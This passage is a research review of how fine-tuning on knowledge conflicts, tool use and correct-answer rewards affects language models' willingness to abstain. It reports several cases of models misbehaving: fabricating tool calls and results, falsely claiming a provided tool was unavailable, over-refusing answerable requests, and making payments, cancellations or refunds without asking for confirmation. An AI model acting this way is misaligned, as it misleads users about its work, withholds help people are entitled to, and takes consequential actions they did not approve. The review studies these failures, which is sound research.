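Two studies from 2024 had already suggested this. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained new facts. They found that a model learns new facts more slowly than facts it already holds, and that it becomes more likely to make things up as it learns them. This suggests that the newness of the facts contributes to the problem, not only the habit of answering. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions come to resemble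 those in its fine-tuning data for such questions. The model learns to invent confident answers if the data contains confident answers, and to abstain if the data contains "I don't know".

### How researchers build data from conflicting sources

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they look up documents and give them to the model along with the question. The documents may contradict one another or what the model learned in training. Researchers fine-tune models on examples of these knowledge conflicts so that the models handle such conflicts better.

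The usual way to create a conflict is to swap names. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), a program finds the correct answer in a passage, replaces every mention with another name of the same type and similar length, and checks that the correct answer no longer appears. In a passage that answers who sang a particular song, for example, "Tami Lynn" becomes "Anne Archer". The passage still reads well but now supports a wrong answer. Only 532 of the 1,000 test questions allowed a clean swap.

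How a model responds to a passage that contradicts its own answer depends on how researchers created the contradiction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies of models not trained on such conflicts. When researchers swapped names in existing passages, the models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. When researchers wrote fluent passages to support the wrong answer, the models followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details left in the swapped passages that still fit the original name. If so, a model fine-tuned on swapped passages might learn to spot mismatched details, which would not help it with a well-written false document.

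Each training example also needs a target response, and this usually teaches the model which source to use. In a dataset that Neeman and colleagues built in 2022, when the name in the passage changes, the target changes to match, so the model learns to follow the text. Other datasets teach the model to follow the text only when it is right. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called TRACE. They check whether the model can answer without the text and whether the text supports the right answer, then label each example "internal", "external" or "both". They discard examples in which neither source supports the answer, because they treat detecting unanswerable questions as a separate problem.

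*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions in a similar way but keeps the ones that Huang and colleagues discard. It uses preference optimisation for training.

| Does the model know the answer? | Does the text contain it? | Target for Huang and colleagues | Preferred by Shin and colleagues | Rejected by Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
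| Yes | No | Correct answer | Correct answer | "I don't know", wrong answers |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Correct answer | "I don't know", wrong answers |
| No | No | No example | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

In the last row, Shin and colleagues reject even the correct answer because the model could reach it only by guessing. In the other three rows, they train the model against saying "I don't know". A dataset that teaches abstention may therefore also contain many examples that discourage it, and the balance between the two depends on how many questions fall into each row.

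### What happens to abstention after conflict training

Huang and colleagues report only exact match, the share of responses that match the correct answer word for word. On single-fact questions with a false passage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 11.3% before training to 37.5% after. With a correct passage, the score rose from 74.4% to 86.9%. The model got better at choosing between sources, but these scores don't show whether abstention changed, because an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero.

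The missing information could matter a great deal on this test, because the untrained model got only 32.3% of the false-passage questions right when it had no passage. For many of the rest, then, neither its memory nor the passage supplied the answer, and abstaining would have been the best response. Huang and colleagues had left such cases out of the training data. They also trained the model not to end its answers early, because conflict training had produced empty and cut-off answers such as "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". This improved accuracy, but one cannot tell from the scores whether it also made the model less likely to abstain.

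Shin and colleagues measure abstention on questions whose answers are in neither the model's knowledge nor the retrieved text, so the questions are unknown rather than unanswerable. After their training, Llama 3.1 8B had an abstention recall of 0.759 and a precision of 0.506, and Qwen3-8B-Base had a recall of 0.408 and a precision of 0.715. They don't report scores from before training with an ordinary prompt. The closest comparison is a prompt that asks the model to judge its own answer, which gave a recall of 0.014 for Llama and 0.048 for Qwen. The Qwen model is also a base model, so it probably had little abstention to lose.

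Training on abstention can also make a model abstain too much. Shin and colleagues compared their method with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that sorts questions in the same way. They tested both on questions about events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries, which the training had not covered. The model trained with Divide-Then-Align abstained on most of the questions it should have, but did badly on the questions it should have answered. Shin and colleagues think it had memorised patterns of refusal.

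Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the most complete before-and-after figures in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They trained four models to judge each retrieved document, name the type of conflict among the documents, and then either answer or reply with a fixed sentence saying the evidence is insufficient. That sentence is the correct reply in 294 of their 943 examples (31.2%). Only 314 examples involve a real disagreement, such as opposing opinions, outdated facts or misinformation. In the rest, the documents agree or add to one another.

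The test has 128 questions that the documents can't answer and 608 that they can. The figures below are for a 1,965-word prompt that states when to refuse.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False-abstention rate before | False-abstention rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
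| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's discrimination (*d*′) from 0.93 to 3.62 but barely changed its criterion, so the model became much better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Mistral-7B also gained recall, but it wrongly declined three times as many answerable questions as before.

With a prompt of only 40 words, the untrained models refused at most 2 of the 128 questions, while the trained ones still refused 115 to 128. This contrast may overstate the effect of training, because the program that scores refusals may miss those that an untrained model phrases in its own words.

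A model could also do well on the test by recognising the source of the refusal examples instead of weighing the evidence. Mishra and colleagues took these examples for both training and testing from the same published collection, and the test examples keep that collection's format for web addresses. The trained models' mistakes suggest that they did not rely only on this shortcut. The answerable questions come from other sources, and those the models wrongly declined mostly had weak support. Other language models had judged that about 42% of the documents supported an answer when the trained models answered, compared with 12% to 20% when they declined.

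### Abstention examples in the training data

Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the final responses without the written reasoning. They call this answer-only training, but the responses still include the refusals, whereas every example in PISTOL has an answer. The table shows how many questions each version declined with the 40-word prompt.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions declined (of 128) | Answerable questions declined (of 608) |
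|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Final responses only | 119 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning and responses | 127 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final responses only | 107 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and responses | 115 | 18 |

Training on the final responses produced almost all of the gain in recall. Adding the reasoning to the training data mainly reduced false abstentions, which fell by about two-thirds. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models trained on the reasoning were also trained on 3% to 6% more source examples and on separate exercises covering parts of the task.

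These results fit the idea that the responses in a model's training data determine whether it learns to answer or abstain. They do not prove it, because Mishra and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on the same questions with the refusals removed.

The kind of abstention example used in training also matters. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained T5-XL, an older Google model, on the dataset from Neeman and colleagues, which teaches abstention by pairing questions with random passages. The model abstained on 98.0% of new questions paired with random passages, but only 1.1% of the time when the passage discussed the question without answering it. It had apparently learned to abstain when the passage was off topic, which is of little use in practice because search systems usually return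 passages on the right subject.

Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, which look answerable, to the training data raised the abstention rate from 1.1% to 99.9%. But Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report a false-abstention rate. ChatGPT wrote the related passages, so the model may also have learned to abstain on text that looked different from its answerable examples.

### The effect of conflict data alone

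To isolate the effect of conflict data, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same examples, add conflict examples to one copy's data, and measure abstention in both. A footnote by Abdumalikov and colleagues comes closest to reporting such a test. They left swapped-name examples out of their training data because these had made no difference to abstention in any of their experiments. They give no figures, and their model, T5-XL, is not a chat model that already abstained before fine-tuning.

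The newer studies don't settle the question. Mishra et al. and Shin et al. combine conflicting sources with abstention examples, so their gains could come entirely from the abstention examples. Huang et al. train without abstention examples but don't measure abstention. If examples with answers teach a model to answer in general, their data should reduce abstention much as PISTOL did. But their examples include a passage with every question, so the model might learn to answer only when it has a text to work from. Asking their trained models the 187 questions about made-up things, with and without a passage, would help decide between these possibilities.

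### Misleading text without further training

A misleading passage can also stop a model from abstaining, even without fine-tuning. Setiawan told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, with a range of 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. About 63% of those answers repeated the false name from the misleading passage, and only 3% were correct.

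Asking the models to reason about the passages first made little difference. A second check compared the model's answer with the one it gave from memory, and withheld the answer if the two disagreed. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers to other questions.

In Setiawan's experiment, abstention fell from at least 97% with missing evidence to about 58% with misleading passages, without any fine-tuning. A researcher who tested the original model with missing evidence and a copy fine-tuned on conflicting sources with misleading passages could mistake this drop for damage from fine-tuning.

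Researchers also disagree about how a model should respond to a misleading passage. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one, because the model should have detected that the text was unreliable. But a model that has learned nothing about Tami Lynn has no basis for rejecting a fluent passage about Anne Archer, and the purpose of retrieval is to have models use such passages. If the model has learned who the singer is, Huang and colleagues train it to name her, while Setiawan's test requires it to abstain. Their training could therefore make a model more accurate while lowering its measured abstention on Setiawan's test.

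## Fine-tuning on tool use

A model can also fetch missing information itself, by calling a tool such as a search engine, a calendar or a customer database. A call takes five steps:

1. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt, with each tool's name, its purpose and its parameters (the details it needs in order to run).
2. The user makes a request, such as "What will the weather be in London tomorrow?"
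3. The model writes a call as structured text, for example `{"name": "get_weather", "city": "London"}`.
4. The software around the model intercepts this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
5. The model reads the result and writes its reply.

Because the model only produces text, it can call a tool that isn't on its list of tools, or make up a result as if the tool had run. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have. The model wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

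A model with tools can abstain in two ways. If no available tool can do the job, it should say so. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants grades from a model that can look up student records but not grades. If the right tool is available but the request leaves out a required parameter, such as the city in a question about the weather, the model should ask for it.

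### Declining to call and declining to answer

A model can decline to call a tool and still invent an answer, and tests differ in how they score this. The best-known test of tool calling, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), has a part called irrelevance detection, which gives the model only tools that don't fit the request and checks that it calls none of them. *UniACE* (2026), which includes this test, instructs its judge to count both a polite refusal and a direct answer as correct. Irrelevance detection therefore measures whether a model declines to call a tool, regardless of whether it also declines to answer.

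A model can even score well on irrelevance detection because it is bad at calling tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% because BFCL's program could not recognise any of its calls. With a more lenient program, it scored 87.5%.

Yin and colleagues' test, SimpleToolHalluBench, is stricter. They chose 296 tools and had GPT-4o write two requests for each, and human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. In one condition, the model has no tools and the request names the tool to use. In the other, the model has one irrelevant tool, called a distractor, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. DeepSeek-R1 judges each response and counts it as tool hallucination if the model uses a tool that can't do the job, claims that a missing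 tool exists, or simply answers the question. The test therefore combines failures to decline a tool call with cases where the model should have declined to answer.

Yin and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and report that most agreed with human judgement, but give no figure. The test also has no requests that the supplied tools can satisfy, so it can't measure how often a model abstains when it shouldn't.

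Unnecessary calls are a separate problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a call improved the answer, because a model may call a relevant tool even when it could answer without it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only correct final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average number of rounds of tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 on competition mathematics. The increase shows that the model called tools more readily, but it doesn't show a loss of abstention because those problems all have answers.

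### Reinforcement learning on SynTool

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on SynTool, a synthetic dataset. Each problem includes a question and a set of tools that the model must combine to answer it. The standard training required the model to write out its reasoning before acting. A second run used the same data, reward function and settings but left out the reasoning. Yin and colleagues also tried two remedies on the model trained with reasoning.

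| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

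The model trained with reasoning became much better at SynTool and almost stopped abstaining, though its scores on instruction-following tests fell only slightly. Some loss of abstention is to be expected, because the supplied tools can solve every SynTool problem and the model never earns a reward for saying that it lacks the right tool. This applies with or without reasoning, and both runs raised the hallucination rate.

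The system prompt may also have contributed to the 100% in the distractor condition. It instructs the model to call functions "if needed" but never mentions declining. For reasoning models, it also calls for reasoning followed by a function call, the pattern that training rewarded. The no-tool prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant", so the rise from 34.8% to 90.2% there is stronger evidence that training changed the model's behaviour.

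### Whether reasoning is the main cause

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is most closely associated with reasoning itself, not with reinforcement learning in general. The matched runs support this, since the no-tool rate rose by 55 points with reasoning and by only 7 without it. But the run with reasoning also learned the task better, with its reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other run. It may have hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly to use the supplied tools, which SynTool rewards.

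As a rough estimate, if hallucination rose in proportion to reward, the run without reasoning would have hallucinated about 25 points more in the no-tool condition by the time its reward had risen by 0.23. That is nearly half of the 55-point rise seen with reasoning. With a distractor, the same calculation gives 34 of the 45 points. There is no particular reason to expect exact proportionality, but the difference in reward could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would compare the two models at the same reward. Yin and colleagues saved the model every 100 training steps, so they may already have a version trained with reasoning whose reward was close to 0.28.

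They also trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Hallucination rose in both conditions as the model got better at mathematics, although they publish these rates only as a graph. This is good evidence that the increase doesn't depend on training with tools. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they did no matched GSM8K run without reasoning. Every GSM8K problem also has an answer, so the training may have taught the model to always give one.

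Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, which allows a comparison of reasoning without a change in weights. In the no-tool condition, switching it on raised hallucination from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 4 and 11 extra responses out of 296. With a distractor, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% in the smaller model and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the larger, but Yin and colleagues give reasoning and non-reasoning models different system prompts in that condition. Reasoning before a reply therefore seems to increase hallucination somewhat, but by far less than the SynTool training did.

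In six other pairs, the reasoning model hallucinated more than its ordinary counterpart in both conditions. Developers had trained the two models in each of these pairs differently, so other parts of the training could explain the gap.

### Prompting and preference optimisation

The prompt's warning against using any tool that wasn't explicitly provided had almost no effect. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour was too ingrained for a simple instruction to change. But the warning was a weak test of prompting. In the distractor condition, the irrelevant tool was explicitly provided, so using it did not break the rule. The warning also gave the model no alternative, such as saying that it couldn't help.

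DPO worked better. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response said so and the rejected one made up a call and its result. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it and the rejected one declined. Hallucination fell substantially but stayed above the original model's rates, and the model lost nearly half of the reward it had gained from training. The lower reward could mean the model had started to decline tasks it could do or that it used the tools less well, and the two are hard to separate without a false-abstention rate.

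Some researchers have made models abstain more often without losing accuracy on ordinary tool calls by changing the examples in the training data. Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but their evidence is too narrow to support this because they tested only two remedies on one small model.

### What the training data rewards

Ross and colleagues observe that most public tool-use datasets contain many examples of calling a tool and considerably fewer of not calling one when tools are available. They identify only one public training dataset that covers unsuitable tools and missing information, and it doesn't label those examples separately.

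When2Call was built to measure and correct the imbalance. The right response is a tool call for 1,295 of its 3,652 test questions, a request for a missing parameter for 1,062, and an admission that no available tool can help for the other 1,295. The unsuitable tools are on the same subject as the question, which makes them harder to reject than those in BFCL. Every question requires a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. When2Call therefore measures declining to call a tool separately from declining to answer.

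Ross and colleagues compared three versions of NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. They trained the first on existing tool-use data. For the second, they added When2Call examples to the supervised fine-tuning. For the third, they applied a form of preference optimisation to the first version, with the right When2Call response as the preferred one and a wrong response as the rejected one. The table counts a response as an abstention if the model asks for more information or says it can't help.

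| Training | Abstained when it should (of 2,357) | Abstained when it should have called (of 1,295) | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool data | 883 (37%) | 27 (2%) | 1.72 | 1.18 |
| With supervised When2Call examples | 1,658 (70%) | 141 (11%) | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| With When2Call preference optimisation | 1,887 (80%) | 286 (22%) | 1.61 | −0.04 |

Training on When2Call roughly doubled abstention recall, but discrimination (*d*′) hardly changed. The trained models mainly abstained more often overall, including much more often on requests they could have handled. They did get better at choosing the right kind of abstention. When no tool could help, the model said so on 218 of the 1,295 questions before this training, 520 after supervised training and 850 after preference optimisation.

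These counts may underrate the trained models. They come from a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to four prewritten responses, and a model may abstain in words that the test doesn't include. When a judge instead read free responses to 300 of the questions, the preference-optimised version's score rose from 52.4 to 66.1 out of 100.

Whether preference optimisation causes too much abstention depends on the test. On BFCL requests that need a call, the preference-optimised version was about as accurate as the first version (62.5% and 62.2%), while the version with supervised When2Call examples fell to 57.5%. On When2Call itself, the preference-optimised version wrongly abstained on 22% of the requests that needed a call. When Ross and colleagues randomly paired tools with unrelated questions in the training data of a 4-billion-parameter model, the model called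 tools too rarely.

All three versions were trained on tool use, and Ross and colleagues report no scores from before that training. Their results show that a tool-trained model may rarely abstain and that better data can correct this, but they don't show that tool training reduced its abstention.

### Tool training before and after

Kovalenko and Redchych compared models before and after supervised training on tool use. They used LoRA to train small models on about 21,000 examples, roughly 6,000 from their own office tasks and the rest from public datasets. They also varied the training data for Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often the model called no tool when the tools were irrelevant, and how accurate its calls were when a suitable tool existed.

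| Training data for Qwen3-4B | No call with irrelevant tools | Accuracy with a suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Office tasks and public data | 95.8% | 31.4% |
| Same, with stock refusals removed | 75.0% | 84.8% |
| Refusals removed, plus tasks whose tool is missing | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| Refusals removed, plus near-miss declines | 89.6% | 86.7% |

After training on the first mix, the model answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, even though each request came with a suitable one and the original model had called a tool every time. In 255 of those responses, the model said it had no access to the tool it had just been given. Kovalenko and Redchych traced these failures to stock refusals in the public data, such as statements that the model lacked the necessary tools.

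They then removed 1,751 examples with such refusals and limited the number of other examples that began without a tool call. Tool calling recovered, but irrelevance detection fell below the original model's score. After training on the same cleaned data, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell much further, from 81.2% to 35.4%. Phi-4-mini's score fell from 87.5%, by the lenient count, to 73.8%. Falcon3-3B's score stayed at about 34%, so the loss does not occur in every model.

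The kind of abstention example also matters. Adding tasks whose necessary tool was missing did not improve irrelevance detection. Near-miss declines, in which the available tools are on the right subject but can't do the task, restored it to the original level. They made up only 7% of the training examples and used the original model's own responses as targets. Similarly, Abdumalikov and colleagues found that training on off-topic passages did not teach a model to recognise when a related passage lacked the answer.

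Training on near-miss declines also made the model more likely to act without asking for confirmation. On shopping tools that were not in its training data, it paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 64 times in 547 tasks, compared with 24 times for the version trained without these examples and 7 times for the original model.

None of the training mixes taught Qwen3-4B to ask which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant. The original model also failed all of these tasks, so the training did not remove an existing ability. But the improvement on tasks with irrelevant tools did not carry over to ambiguous requests.

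Two other studies also improved abstention during tool training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, describes adding lists of tools to training conversations in which the model calls none. The 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its predecessor's score on irrelevance detection. The developers credit the added lists, although other parts of the training also differed. *When History Lies* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to use tools correctly when the earlier conversation is misleading. The model's rate of unsupported tool calls on When2Call fell from 50% to 34%, with no drop in overall BFCL accuracy.

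### Irrelevance detection in 2026

Recent models still call irrelevant tools fairly often. In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported average irrelevance-detection scores of 80.2% for leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 62.5% for open models. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports 84.9% for an agent working alone and 89.6% to 91.0% when a second model reviews each call before it runs.

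These scores are a poor basis for ranking models across studies. Qwen3-4B's 88.8% is higher than Zeng and colleagues' average for leading models, but the difference probably reflects the prompts, test questions or scoring program as well as ability. All of the scores measure whether a model declines to call a tool, so a model can raise its score by inventing an answer instead of a call.

### Ordinary questions after tool training

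There is much less evidence on whether tool training also makes models answer ordinary unanswerable questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declines to answer after being trained by reinforcement learning to search Wikipedia. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the trained models abstained on 0.2% to 1.7% of questions, although they got 44% to 52% wrong.

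Zhang and colleagues give no abstention rate for the model before training, so these figures don't show that training reduced abstention. The questions come from standard tests and are answerable, although the model may not know the answers. It would still have avoided many errors by abstaining more often.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning depended heavily on the model's earlier training. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the original model trained directly with reinforcement learning abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searching abstained on only 1.8%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses a model sometimes produces, and after training on those examples the model almost never abstained.

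The closest before-and-after evidence comes from the no-tool condition of SimpleToolHalluBench. Models are asked for information they can't know without tools, such as a restaurant's current opening hours. Each request is effectively an unanswerable question, and an invented answer counts as a failure. But each request also includes an instruction to use a named tool, and the published failure rates don't separate invented answers from invented tool calls. No study appears to have tested a model before and after tool training on ordinary unanswerable questions, such as those in AbstentionBench, with all mention of tools removed.

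## Training for reasoning with rewards for correct answers

Yin and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics, without tools, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve reasoning. They found that the training made the model more likely to invent tool calls. Rewarding correct answers is also a reason to expect models to abstain less.

### What the reward favours

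When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", gets 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining even if the model has only a one in a hundred chance of being right.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model write several responses to the same problem. Training then makes each response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. For example, if correct responses earn 1 and all others earn 0, a group of two correct responses, two errors and one "I don't know" has an average reward of 0.4. The correct responses are 0.6 above the average, and the errors and the abstention are all 0.4 below it, so training discourages the abstention as much as it discourages an error. If all five responses fail, their rewards all equal the average, and the problem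 does not push the model towards answering or abstaining. The pressure against abstention therefore comes from problems that the model can sometimes solve.

This habit is reasonable on the training problems, which all have answers, but it does harm if it carries over to unanswerable questions.

Now suppose that some training questions are unanswerable and that abstaining on those earns 1. Let *q* be the probability that a given question is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and let *p* be its chance of being right if the question is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average and abstaining earns *q*. Abstaining pays if

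*q* > (1 − *q*)*p*, which is the same as *q* > *p* / (1 + *p*).

At *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375. Its maximum is 0.5, when the model is certain to solve any answerable version of the problem. At *p* = 0.1 it is only 0.09, so on hard problems even a slight suspicion that the problem is unanswerable is enough to favor abstaining. The same rule can therefore also teach a model to abstain on problems that are merely difficult.

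*q* equals the share of unanswerable questions in the training data only if the model cannot distinguish them from answerable ones. If 10% of the questions were unanswerable, such a model would do better to answer whenever its chance of success was above 11%. A small share of unanswerable questions can therefore teach abstention only if the model can partly recognise them.

Developers can also penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and abstaining earns zero, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is one half when *k* = 1.

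### The same incentive in tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make confident errors because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) formalizes the argument about evaluation. A binary grader scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Eight widely cited tests grade this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

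A test affects a model's behaviour only if developers train on it or use its scores to decide what to keep, whereas reinforcement learning uses the grading rule to update the weights directly. The argument also applies better to questions with answers the model doesn't know than to questions with no answer. No guess can earn a reward on an unanswerable question, so a model that was certain a question was unanswerable would lose nothing by abstaining. Binary grading discourages abstention on these questions only because the model is rarely certain, or because a habit of guessing spreads from other questions.

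Grading may not be the only cause of overconfident errors. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites a theoretical account by Guo and Li that traces them to the pressure to store facts in limited space. If this account is right, better grading would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured abstention before and after this kind of training. They trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 problems, or about five passes through the data.

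Their reward rule gives 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question, as in the derivation above. But in the standard runs, every question came from the original collection, so *q* was zero and abstaining never earned a reward.

They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions:

- UMWP has mathematics word problems that people labelled unanswerable. Shi and colleagues used 600 questions from this dataset.
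- SelfAware has factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.
- SUM has 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini altered to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and that people then checked.

In one SUM problem, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, but the problem no longer includes where the set begins, so there are many solutions. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

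The table shows abstention recall after standard training. Shi and colleagues call it the refusal rate.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Shi and colleagues report that abstention fell substantially for every model on every set. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's recall on UMWP fell from 0.30 to 0.08. But the models rarely abstained even before training, when their average recall across the three sets was between 0 and 0.2. The headline finding that training can cut abstention by more than 80% must therefore describe a relative fall rather than a drop in percentage points.

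The low scores on SelfAware are the best evidence of damage beyond the subject of training, because its questions are not about mathematics. The prompt may explain some of the low scores, however. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question telling the model to put "I don't know" in a box if it did not know the answer, and they counted only that exact phrase as abstention. During standard training, the model received no reward whenever it followed this instruction. It may have learned to ignore this particular instruction, and might still abstain in other words if asked differently.

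The prompt and scoring method greatly affect measured recall. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 0.30 on UMWP and averaged no more than about 0.2 across benchmarks, so its initial recall on SelfAware cannot have been much above 0.3. Liang and colleagues measured 0.71 on SelfAware for the same model before this training, using a different prompt and a definition that includes expressions of uncertainty. The gap between the two SelfAware figures is larger than the fall Shi and colleagues measured on UMWP.

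### Readiness to answer after training

Shi and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained on answerable questions, so their results don't show whether the models got worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones or answered more of both. Liang and colleagues measured abstention on both kinds of question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and trained one version without unanswerable questions for comparison. Their test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions, mostly from the datasets in AbstentionBench.

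| Version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | Accuracy on answerable | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.43 | 1.10 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.87 | 2.14 |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so its discrimination (*d*′) was negative. Training almost stopped it from abstaining, but its few remaining abstentions were mostly on unanswerable questions, so its discrimination improved by this measure. The *d*′ after training is imprecise because it depends on a handful of abstentions on answerable questions.

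This experiment does not exactly repeat the one by Shi and colleagues, because its reward subtracted a point for abstaining on an answerable question, so even a hopeless guess scored better than abstaining. The size of the loss also depends on whether the supervised stage kept its unanswerable examples. If it did, the loss should be measured from the 51.9% that the model reached after supervised fine-tuning alone, and reinforcement learning removed far more abstention than the table shows.

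### Changing the reward

If the reward causes the loss, changing the reward should change how often models abstain. Liang and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. In these runs, about 30% of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable. The model received a reward of 1 for abstaining on one of these and correctly explaining what was missing, and 0.3 for abstaining without a correct explanation.

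With a penalty of *k*, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering if *q* > (*p* + *k*) / (1 + *p* + *k*), assuming the model earns the full reward for abstaining on unanswerable questions. The thresholds in the table are for *p* = 0.6.

| Penalty | Predicted threshold for *q* | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.28 | −0.29 |
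| 0.5 | 0.52 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.30 | 0.18 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 barely changed discrimination but made the model less willing to abstain, as the derivation predicts. Contrary to the prediction, increasing the penalty from 0.5 to 1 did not raise the criterion further. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance could explain a difference of that size.

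*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment in which the model receives an adjustable reward for "I don't know". If that reward is 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 30%. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

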